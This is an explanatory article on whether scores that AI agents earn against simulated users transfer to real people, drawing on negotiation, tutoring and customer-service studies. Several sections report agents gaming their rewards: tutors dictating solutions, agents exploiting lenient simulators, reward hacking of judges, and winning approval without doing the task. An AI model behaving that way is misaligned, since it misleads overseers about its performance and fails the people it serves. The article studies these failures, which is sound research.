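# Do conversation outcomes measured with simulated counterparts transfer to real people?

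## Conversation outcomes, simulated counterparts and what transfer means

Developers often train and test AI agents that negotiate, tutor or serve customers by having them talk with a simulator, a program that plays the other bargainer, the student or the customer. When the conversation ends, a scoring rule rates the outcome. It is still an open question how well these scores predict outcomes with real people, and how well training based on them prepares agents for those conversations.

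Conversation outcomes with simulated counterparts can differ a good deal from outcomes with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one customer-service agent for an airline and an online shop on the same 165 tasks, first with language models as the customers and then with 451 people. The agent completed 63.6% of requests with the people and up to 77.8% with the simulators, depending on which model played the customer.

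### Scoring a conversation by its ending

An outcome reward is a single number for a whole conversation. Bargaining gives a clear example. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each has a private list of what the items are worth. All the items together are worth 10 points to each player. The players chat, settle on a division, and separately enter what they think they agreed. Each player's reward is the value of their own share. If they reach no deal, or enter different ones, both get zero.

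For a tutor the natural ending is a student who can now solve the problem. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, let a tutor model and a simulated student talk through a maths problem and then had the student model answer it several times. The fraction of right answers is the core of the reward. A tutor can push that fraction up by dictating the solution, so other language models read the conversation as judges, and the full formula is

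r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

where r_sol is the fraction of right answers, r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the fine. The fine matters. With λ at zero, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, and the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With λ at 1.5 it gave the solution away in 5.4%, and the rise shrank to 21.2 points. A cheaper variant, in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), skips the rest of the conversation and uses a model's prediction of whether the student's next reply will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, that model rates the correct one as likelier 76% of the time; guessing would manage 50%.

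In customer service, the outcome is the state of the company's records when the conversation ends. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the airline and shop tasks that Zhou and colleagues later used. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent scores 1 if the water bottle's return is the only change in the final database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores 0. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could score 1 improperly, for instance by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

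### Learning from the score

Reinforcement learning uses such a number to change a model's behaviour by trial and error. In the tutoring study, the tutor's current policy (its rule for choosing the next message given the conversation so far) produces eight complete conversations about the same problem, and each receives one reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group, then makes the tutor's messages from above-average conversations more probable and those from below-average conversations less probable. All the tutor's messages in a conversation get equal credit or blame, because the single reward doesn't distinguish the messages that helped from those that didn't. The adjusted tutor then has new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

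This kind of training doesn't update the student model, but the student's replies determine what the tutor can find out. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the user as the environment's transition function, which means that, given the conversation so far and the agent's latest message, the user determines the situation the agent faces next.

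The training loop needs many conversations, which is the main reason for simulating the other party. In the tutoring study, one pass through the 10,000 training problems, at eight conversations each, takes 80,000 conversations. Lewis and colleagues paid online workers $0.15 for each bargaining dialogue, with a $0.05 bonus for a top score. At that rate, 80,000 conversations would cost $12,000 before bonuses, and the developers would have to wait while people typed them. Recorded conversations are no substitute because they contain only the moves that earlier systems made, as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*. Suh and colleagues add that simulation is safer, since a half-trained agent can make mistakes without hurting anyone. A simulator can also play the same customer repeatedly, whereas a person would know the answers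 by the second attempt. Yao and colleagues ran the same tasks many times and found that an agent with a success rate of about 61% on single attempts at the shop tasks had only about a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts.

### How a simulator produces a turn

Researchers began building statistical user simulators in the late 1990s, before large language models existed, to work with spoken dialogue systems that booked flights or found restaurants by voice. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini used recorded dialogues to estimate which type of user reply was most likely after each type of system prompt. Their model used only the latest prompt, so a simulated caller could ask to fly from New York and, one turn later, to New York. Later designs gave the caller a fixed goal and some memory. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann,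 Stuttle and colleagues trained a flight-booking strategy against the 1997 model. The strategy scored 129.9 with that same simulator, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system, but only 62.9 with a simulator that had a goal and a memory.

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, presented the agenda-based design that then spread widely. The program draws a goal, such as finding the name, address and phone number of a bar that serves beer in the town centre. It converts the goal into a stack of pending moves with a goodbye at the bottom, and each turn it takes one or more moves off the top. If the system answers the opening request with a wine bar and a question about price, the program adds a cheap price range to the stack and, above it, a correction about the drinks. Its next line is therefore "No,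 beer please!", and it leaves the price for the following turn. Simulators of this kind are usually called rule-based, but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that the framework is really probabilistic, since chance can decide, for example, how many moves come off the stack at once.

Writing the rules for a simulated user takes work, and *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes even a restaurant search as full of corner cases. But a rule-based simulator doesn't need the thousands of annotated dialogues that a learned one requires. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) avoided hand-written rules by replacing the stack with a neural network that predicts the user's next moves from the whole dialogue history. Neither approach eliminated the difference between simulated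 users and real callers, which the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the major limitation of training against simulated users.

With general language models, a developer could then write a simulator in an afternoon. A role-playing simulator is such a model with a prompt. In τ-bench, GPT-4 receives the conversation so far and Mei Davis's instructions, which also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief, and it generates her next message. It ends the conversation by producing a special stop marker. The agent never sees the instructions. Suh and colleagues used a prompt with lines such as "As a user, avoid being too detailed in your responses", which hints at a common problem with these models. They are trained to be helpful assistants, so they make oddly helpful customers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants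 make worse simulators. Simulators also drop goals during long tasks, which *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the common practice of asking the model to track progress and write the message in a single step. *ARGUS* brings back the agenda by having the model update a stack of goals before it writes each message.

A fine-tuned simulator starts from the same sort of model but is trained further on messages that people wrote. Suh and colleagues took WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and used another language model to summarise what each person wanted. They then trained their simulator to produce the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. In use, it works much like a role-player, taking a goal and the conversation history and producing a message. When Naous and colleagues used their own fine-tuned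 simulator, UserLM, to play the user in coding and maths conversations, the success rate of the assistant GPT-4o fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

### Level, ranking and training transfer

"The results transfer" can mean at least three things. Here S(π) is policy π's average reward with the simulator, and H(π) is its average reward with people.

- Level transfer: S(π) equals H(π), near enough for the purpose at hand.
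- Ranking transfer: if one agent has the higher S, it also has the higher H.
- Training transfer: if training against the simulator raises S, it also raises H.

The scores below are invented.

| Agent | Requests completed with the simulator | Requests completed with people |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 48% |
| Y | 72% | 57% |
| X after training against the simulator | 88% | 47% |

Level transfer fails in every row, where the simulated and real scores differ by 12, 15 and 41 points. Ranking transfer holds between the original X and Y, so a company choosing between those two on simulated scores would choose correctly. It fails once the trained X is included, because the trained X ranks first in simulation and last with real people. Training transfer also fails, since X gained 28 points in simulation and lost one with real people. A simulator that ranks existing agents correctly may therefore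 still be a poor one to train against. Conversely, a simulator accurate to within three points can put two agents in the wrong order if they are only two points apart.

The case in the last row has occurred in practice. When Suh and colleagues trained a general-purpose assistant against a role-playing simulator, its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared it with the untrained version on writing tasks, they preferred it 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The same training against their fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that people preferred 58.1% of the time.

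Many older results bear on only some of the three. The agenda simulator of 2007 trained a tourist-information system over 60,000 simulated dialogues, with 20 points for success and one point off per turn, and the average reward settled at about 14. Forty people then held 160 dialogues with the system, of which 90.6% succeeded, with an average of 5.59 turns. The same formula gives 0.906 × 20 − 5.59, or about 12.5, so the level transferred fairly well (the true figure would be somewhat lower, since the count of turns stopped once the system had named a suitable venue). Training clearly helped, since the system had started from random behaviour. But the trial tested no other system, so it could not show whether a competent hand-written one would have done better.

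### Lifelike simulators, useful scores and real people

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users write longer and tidier messages than real ones and are more easily satisfied, which is a good reason to expect inflated scores. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues also tested four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than it did with people. They attribute this to the simulators' inability to follow complicated instructions. The 17-point fall in GPT-4o's success with UserLM shows that UserLM is a harder partner, but it would take a comparison with people to show that it is difficult in the same ways they are.

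Even a perfectly lifelike simulated customer would not fix a reward that checks the wrong thing. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a database score of 0 to be successes, and 33% of those with a score of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Known faults in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, an agent could score exactly the same with real people as with simulated ones, and the score would still be a poor measure of whether people got what they wanted.

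The "real people" in many of these studies are paid role-players. Zhou and colleagues recruited theirs on the crowd-work site Prolific and gave them a customer to play, and they acknowledge that this differs from pursuing a genuine need. A role-player loses no money if the refund for Mei Davis's water bottle goes wrong. In the bargaining game, a worker who refused every offer gave up at most a five-cent bonus. Suh and colleagues came somewhat closer to real motives by letting participants pick a writing topic they knew something about. Students in class do lack the knowledge they are asking about, but a teacher has usually chosen the task, and they may not care much how it turns out. Customers with their own money at stake can hang up, lie about the damage or try again later with a different story. Role-players therefore provide decent evidence on how people phrase a request and how much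 they volunteer, but much weaker evidence on patience, walking away or gaming the agent. The 63.6% rate in the airline and shop tasks was measured with role-players, and the rate with paying customers could be higher or lower.

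## Why training against a simulator can widen the gap with people

A simulator can predict an agent's score with people quite well before training and badly afterwards. Training changes what the agent writes, which leads to conversations unlike those the developer checked, and the simulator's replies in them may be far less realistic. Reinforcement-learning theory provides a bound on the resulting error, but it holds only under a condition that training tends to break.

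### How errors in single replies add up

With the counterpart as the agent's environment, take a conversation of T turns, each made up of an agent message and a reply, with a final reward between 0 and 1. Assume that, whatever the conversation so far, the simulator's distribution of replies differs from people's by at most e in total variation. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of replies. If simulated customers accept a voucher 30% of the time, real ones accept it 25% of the time, and both otherwise refuse, it is 0.05.)

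Now let the same agent hold two conversations side by side, one with the simulator and one with a person. The two distributions of first replies overlap by at least 1 − e, so one can draw the replies jointly in such a way that they match with at least that probability, while each still follows its own distribution. After matching replies the agent is in the same position in both conversations and can send the same next message, so the argument applies again at the second turn. All T replies therefore match with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Identical conversations earn identical rewards, and the rewards of different ones can't differ by more than 1. With S(π) and H(π) again standing for policy π's average reward with the simulator and with people,

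|S(π) − H(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T · e

The last step holds because the chance of at least one mismatch can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. For T = 10 and e = 0.05, T · e is 0.5, which is half the scale.

This result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the usual linear form overstates the possible gap, because it keeps adding errors after the two conversations have diverged. The middle expression gives 0.40 for the same numbers. At 30 turns the linear limit is 1.5, which is impossible for a reward between 0 and 1, while the middle expression gives 0.79. No general limit can be tighter than the middle expression, because some cases reach it. Suppose simulated customers never hang up, real ones have a 5% chance of hanging up at every turn, and the request succeeds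 if the customer stays for all ten. The simulated score is 1 and the real one is 0.60, a gap of 0.40.

Choosing a policy by its simulated score can lead to a loss twice as large as the error in a single score. The simulator may overrate the chosen policy by 0.40 and underrate the truly best policy by 0.40, so the chosen policy could score up to 0.80 less with people than the best one would. If the agent can earn a point at every turn instead of one reward at the end, the factor T grows to T squared, as in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024).

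For free text, it makes more sense to calculate e by grouping replies by what they do (accept, refuse, ask the price) than by exact wording, provided the agent reacts the same way to different wordings within a group. Two people rarely type the same sentence, so even an excellent simulator would have an e close to 1 over exact wordings, and the limit would be useless. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make a similar point in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, using the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is a poor copy of the room but still gets every policy's score right.

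### Training moves the agent to where the simulator is wrong

The derivation is valid only if e holds in the conversations that the policy reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma that makes this explicit by averaging the error over the situations the policy visits. A developer who compares the simulator with recorded conversations measures e for the policies that produced the recordings, but the trained policy will have other conversations. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step, which an optimiser can learn to reach repeatedly.

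An invented bargaining example shows how this happens. An agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for x of 10 points. The simulator accepts any demand up to 9 with probability 0.9 and refuses anything higher. People accept with probability 1 − (x/10)², so they nearly always agree to a small demand and rarely to a large one. On demands up to 9, the agent averages 0.9x points with the simulator and x(1 − x²/100) with people.

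| Demand | Simulator accepts | People accept | Average points with the simulator | Average points with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 91% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 90% | 75% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 5.8 | 90% | 66% | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 90% | 51% | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 19% | 8.1 | 1.7 |

An agent that starts out demanding 3 points gets almost exactly the same average score with the simulator as with people, so a developer who tested the simulator at that demand would find it accurate. But each extra point demanded adds 0.9 to the simulated average, so training pushes the demand up to 9. With people, raising the demand x slightly changes the average score by 1 − 3x²/100 per point, which reaches zero at x = 10/√3, or about 5.8. Beyond that, asking for more lowers the score. Training therefore triples the agent's simulated score but lowers its score with people by about a point. The difference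 between the two acceptance rates, e, grows from 0.01 to 0.71, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

Such a lenient partner is plausible. In the books, hats and balls game, about 80% of the recorded human dialogues end in agreement. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained to imitate these dialogues therefore tends to agree to bad deals too.

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an adversary, a policy that searches for the largest difference between simulated and real scores. On continuous control tasks, this cut the simulator's prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The equivalent for conversations would be to have people talk with agents built to find the simulator's weak spots, then retrain the simulator on what those people wrote. That seems sensible, but using people gives up some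 of the savings that made simulation attractive.

### Reward over-optimization

In the table, the real score rises until the demand reaches 5.8 and then falls, while the simulated score keeps rising. This pattern is called reward over-optimization, and it can appear whenever a model is trained on a measurable proxy for the real goal. Early in training, there is usually plenty of behaviour that scores badly on both measures, such as asking for too little, and removing it improves both scores. Once that behaviour is gone, further gains in the simulated score increasingly come from behaviour that the two measures score differently. The simulated score alone can't be used to tell when the real score has started to fall.

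Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, found a similar effect in customer service. They trained an agent against a customer simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and based the reward on an exact check of the final database. They set the simulator's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, though it didn't drop with the original simulator. The agent trained at 1.0 had lower training rewards, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so we can't tell from this experiment when the peak would have come with people.

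### Three sources of the gap

Some agents fail with people because they face situations that didn't come up in training. People rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, while role-playing models are so predictable that Suh and colleagues describe them as a nearly deterministic environment. An agent trained only with such a model has had no practice with a customer who answers the wrong question, and may respond badly.

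In simulator exploitation, by contrast, the agent has learned a definite behavior, but the wrong one. The demand for 9 points is an example. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to, may cause another. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with an agent's mistakes, which would let the agent raise its reward by getting their approval without doing the task.

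Errors in the score, like the database checks that often disagreed with participants' own verdicts, are a separate source of the gap. Suh and colleagues used different sets of language models to judge conversations in training and in testing, because an assistant can overfit to the biases of a particular judge. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally distinguishes such reward hacking from simulator exploitation. In simulator exploitation, the ranking of two policies reverses between two environments with the same reward function, while in reward hacking it reverses between two reward functions in the same environment.

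These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one an agent has. If the agent still scores well with people but they say their problem wasn't solved, the scoring rule is at fault, and a better simulator won't help. If its score drops, the transcripts may show whether the agent was confused or was confidently repeating a move that had earned reward with the simulator. Zeng and colleagues call their result simulator hacking. Their database check makes a lenient judge an unlikely explanation, since they used the same kind of check with both customers. But an agent that had only overfitted to one customer's phrasing would produce much the same curves, and a more varied customer would help in either case.

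### Why self-play works in Go but not in bargaining or teaching

Go programs have reached superhuman strength through self-play, training only against copies of themselves. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, σ* and τ*, such that neither player can do better by switching alone. Let v be the first player's average payoff, u(σ*, τ*). If the opponent could push that payoff below v by switching to some other strategy τ, the opponent would gain the same amount, and the pair wouldn't be an equilibrium. So u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ, which means that a first player using σ* averages at least v against any person, however skilled or unusual their play.

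The guarantee holds only for the equilibrium strategy, which training against one fixed opponent doesn't produce. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time guarantees an average score of zero against any opponent. Against a simulator that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, the best reply is to always play paper, but a person who notices this will play scissors and win.

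Outside zero-sum games, even an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect the agent against a counterpart who plays differently than expected. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies alone, but a switch may still hurt both. For example, if two parties are dividing 10 points in whole numbers and one would accept any positive share, it is an equilibrium for the agent to demand 9 and leave 1. A person who finds this insulting and refuses loses 1 point, and the agent loses 9. No demand guarantees the agent any points, because the other party can always refuse.

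*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks the branch where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent. Its human opponent makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7. In the other game, both players receive the same payoff, and the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well. Its human partner makes a mistake, so both players get 1.

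Teaching is more like a cooperative game, since tutor and student both want the student to learn. The value of a hint depends on how the student uses it. Agents that train together can also develop private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. A tutor trained together with a simulated student could similarly develop explanations that work for the simulated student but not for people.

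### The cooking game

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and both get 20 points for each onion soup they serve. They collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other. They used half of the games to train a model that imitated human play, and the other half to train a second imitation model as a stand-in for people in tests. One agent learned by self-play, another trained with a changing population of agents, and a third with the first imitation model.

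The self-play agent did very well with its own copy and far worse with the stand-in. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all five kitchens was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation model couldn't do.

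In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents that expected everyone to walk in one direction collided with people until the people gave way. The agents mostly failed in unfamiliar situations, since they had never met a partner who behaved differently. The imitation model also had weaknesses. A planning program that relied on it got stuck in loops when paired with the second imitation model, although both models were built from the same kind of human data.

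The experiment didn't show whether the third agent did better because its partner was human-like or just because its partner was more erratic. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but they suggested testing it by training one agent through self-play across many kitchens, so that it couldn't learn habits that suit only one.

Later work found variety among training partners more useful than earlier researchers had expected. One popular method trains the agent with self-play partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training, so that some are clumsy. These partners can still all share the same preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the training partners make onion soup. When the agent works with someone who prefers tomatoes, it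 spoils their soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately produced partners with different conventions. In a test with 25 people, the resulting agent was the only one to beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner.

In 2025 Jha and colleagues ran roughly the test that Carroll and colleagues had wanted, and found that self-play across many generated kitchens carried over to human partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. When 73 people played with six agents in random order, the combined method scored best, even though it had never trained on the two test kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable. Its training partners were all self-play agents, so human data seems less necessary in this game than it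 did in 2019. But the study didn't include an agent trained with a human imitation model, so it doesn't show whether human data would still help. A cook also has only six possible actions. Covering what a customer might type is much harder, and even a varied set of language models may be polite in the same ways.

### When an inaccurate simulator can still rank agents

A simulator's errors matter less for choosing between two agents than for predicting their scores. Let b(π) = S(π) − H(π) be the amount by which the simulator overrates policy π. For two policies π and μ, the simulated lead differs from the real one by b(π) − b(μ), so any error common to both cancels. The simulator ranks the two correctly whenever the simulated lead is larger than the difference between their errors. In the invented table of agents X and Y, Y led by 12 points and the errors were 15 and 12, so the order was correct.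 The trained X led Y by 16 points, but the simulator overrated it by 41, and the order was wrong. The bargaining simulator likewise ranks all demands below 5.8 correctly and reverses every pair between 5.8 and 9.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure. A physics program stood in for reality, and a model learned from its data served as the simulator. Across 45 policies per task, the learned model put about 2% of pairs in the wrong order for the cheetah and about 10% for the walker. After the researchers trained ten policies per task a little further inside the learned model, the share of wrongly ordered comparisons was 30% for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. One cheetah policy's score fell from 328.8 to 150.0 in the physics program but barely changed in the learned model,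 going from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, scores in the learned model fell slightly too, unlike in typical over-optimization, but they fell much less than scores in the physics program.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if an agent's choice probabilities can vary continuously, an imperfect simulator must reverse the true order of some pair of policies, unless it ranks every pair correctly or gives them all the same score. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this. The reversals may be tiny, but their possible size grows with the simulator's error and the length of the task. For an effective length of 10 steps and up to one point per step, one policy can't lead by more than about 100 times the per-step error in the simulator while the other leads by more than that in reality. That limit is 0.1 points for an error of 0.001 and 5 points, out of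 a possible 10, for an error of 0.05.

Choosing the best of many agents is harder than comparing two, because the winner is often one that the simulator happened to overrate. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculated how much real performance such a choice could lose in the worst case. When a simulator is used to choose an agent for each task from fifteen or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores guarantees nothing about the chosen agent's real performance. Developers often report such correlations as reassurance, but a simulator can achieve a high one just by scoring easy tasks higher than hard ones, without being able to tell the agents apart. Typical losses would be smaller than Viola's worst-case figures.

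A measure from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) is better suited to the purpose because it weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real difference in performance. But it still compares agents only within a task. In one of Viola's examples, a simulator orders three agents correctly on each of three tasks but exaggerates some differences, so the agent with the highest average simulated score is the worst of the three in reality.

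## Customer service: the same agent tested with simulated and real customers

Customer service allows an unusually well-controlled comparison between simulated and real counterparts, because in τ-bench a person can replace the simulated customer while the agent, tasks and scoring rule stay the same. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the change is due to the customers. Two teams published such comparisons in early 2026.

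### The τ-bench tasks and their errors

τ-bench contains 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, some of them more complicated than Mei Davis's return and exchange. In one shop task, a customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 and then notices that the card has only $1,131 of credit left. The customer first asks to split the payment between two cards. If the agent can't do that, the customer asks to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch every item to its cheapest version, and finally to cancel the whole order.

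The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing orders or flights, but it learns about these fallback requests only if the customer makes them. Since the score depends on the final database, the agent could lose the point if the customer gives up after the first refusal, even if all its replies were correct.

Checking the database against a single correct result makes scoring simple, but some of the answer keys are wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details and others require cancellations that the policy forbids, so Princeton also offers a cleaned set of 26 tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline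 tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It could pass because some customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and leaving the database unchanged then counts as correct. The agent would get the same score with real customers, since it never changes the database, but the score would still not measure how well it serves them.

The simulated customers make mistakes too. For *τ²-Bench*, a successor to the benchmark, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two annotators review each conversation. The simulator made errors in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations, and errors prevented the agent from completing the task in 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively. In a new set of telecom tasks that restrict what the customer can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. Some errors instead let the agent pass when it shouldn't, and *SEATauBench*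 (2026) labels these separately. The label covers customers who supply wrong information or contradict their own instructions. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) has since corrected many of the tasks, but both comparisons with people used the original versions.

### How far the success rates differ

Zhou and colleagues built their agent on GPT-5.2 and recruited three separate groups of people. Each group covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent's success rate with people was 63.6%. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, by as much as 14 percentage points.

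The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept a GPT-4o agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in its training data, so it isn't clear that the rate rose simply because it was a more capable customer. The gap is 8.9 points, while the three most reliable agents on Princeton's leaderboard for the original airline tasks are within five points of each other in accuracy. Developers who test their agents with different simulated customers therefore can't sensibly compare the results.

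An average can look right even when the simulator is wrong about most tasks. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculate a calibration error. They sort the tasks into bands by difficulty, find the difference between the success rates with people and with the simulator in each band, ignore its sign, and take a weighted average:

E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates in band i with people and with the simulator, and wᵢ is that band's share of the human conversations. If a simulator overstates success by 20 points in half of the conversations and understates it by 20 in the other half, its average is right but its calibration error is 20.

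Something like this happened in their own study. They chose 18 shop tasks on which the agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with a simulated customer, and had people in four countries attempt them. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than five points below the simulated figure, but the calibration error was 15.1 points.

Part of any calibration error is noise. When Zhou and colleagues compared their groups of people with each other, using five difficulty bands, the error was 8.1 points. It was also 8.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 9.6 with GPT-4o, and 33.9 with the much older GPT-3.5-turbo. On this measure, the best simulators predicted a group of people's results about as well as another group of people did. The comparison slightly favors the simulators, because each simulator's result is an average over repeated runs, which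 reduces the noise. The model that overstated success by 14 points can't have been among the best, since the calibration error is never smaller than the difference between the two average success rates.

### Do simulators understate success on the hardest tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. On tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. But on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with people.

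How the researchers chose the tasks explains part of the first result. They ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, grouped the tasks into six bands by success rate, from 0% to 100%, and took three from each band. But a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the 0% band probably includes tasks that the agent can sometimes do but failed by chance. The success rate on these tasks would probably rise if the simulated runs were repeated, even with no real customers involved, an effect known as regression to the mean.

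A simple model can roughly estimate the size of the regression to the mean. Suppose the tasks' true success rates in simulation are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tasks that succeeded k times in five runs then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7, so tasks that never succeeded should succeed in about 14% of new simulated runs. A less even spread, fitted to the GPT-4o agent's published record on shop tasks (about 61% success on single attempts and 25% on all eight of eight attempts), gives 13%. Regression to the mean would account for a little under half of the 30.8 points. The rest may be a real failing of the simulator, but it depends on three tasks, and one task with an odd script or a faulty answer key could produce most of it.

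The overstatement in the 60% band is better supported. For k = 3, the two versions of the model predict 57% and 60% on a fresh set of runs, so regression to the mean explains almost none of the 21-point difference. But it does inflate the overall calibration error. Under the same assumptions, even a simulator that matched people perfectly would show an error of six to nine points in this design.

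The model also casts doubt on a smaller result, that the difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues concluded this after they told the simulator to use fewer polite phrases, ran the tasks again, and found that 11 of the 18 moved to a different band. With only five runs per task, about 11 would be expected to move even with the same prompt. Rerunning the original prompt would settle both questions. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all their simulators.

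### How simulated customers talk

In Zhou and colleagues' conversations, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Only 15.3% of people's messages contained a word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, and was more than twice as likely to propose a different approach.

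In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added, without being asked again, that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation", then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to the other one. Customers like GPT-4o are easier to serve because the agent rarely has to draw out missing details or calm them down.

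In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated and human customers wrote messages of similar length, about 13 words on average, so these simulators aren't always wordier than people. Politeness was again more common in simulated messages (39.2%) than in human ones (19.9%). The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. Failures with simulated customers were more often the agent's fault alone (48.9%, compared with 24.5% for human customers) and less often the customer's fault alone (40.0%, compared with 62.2%).

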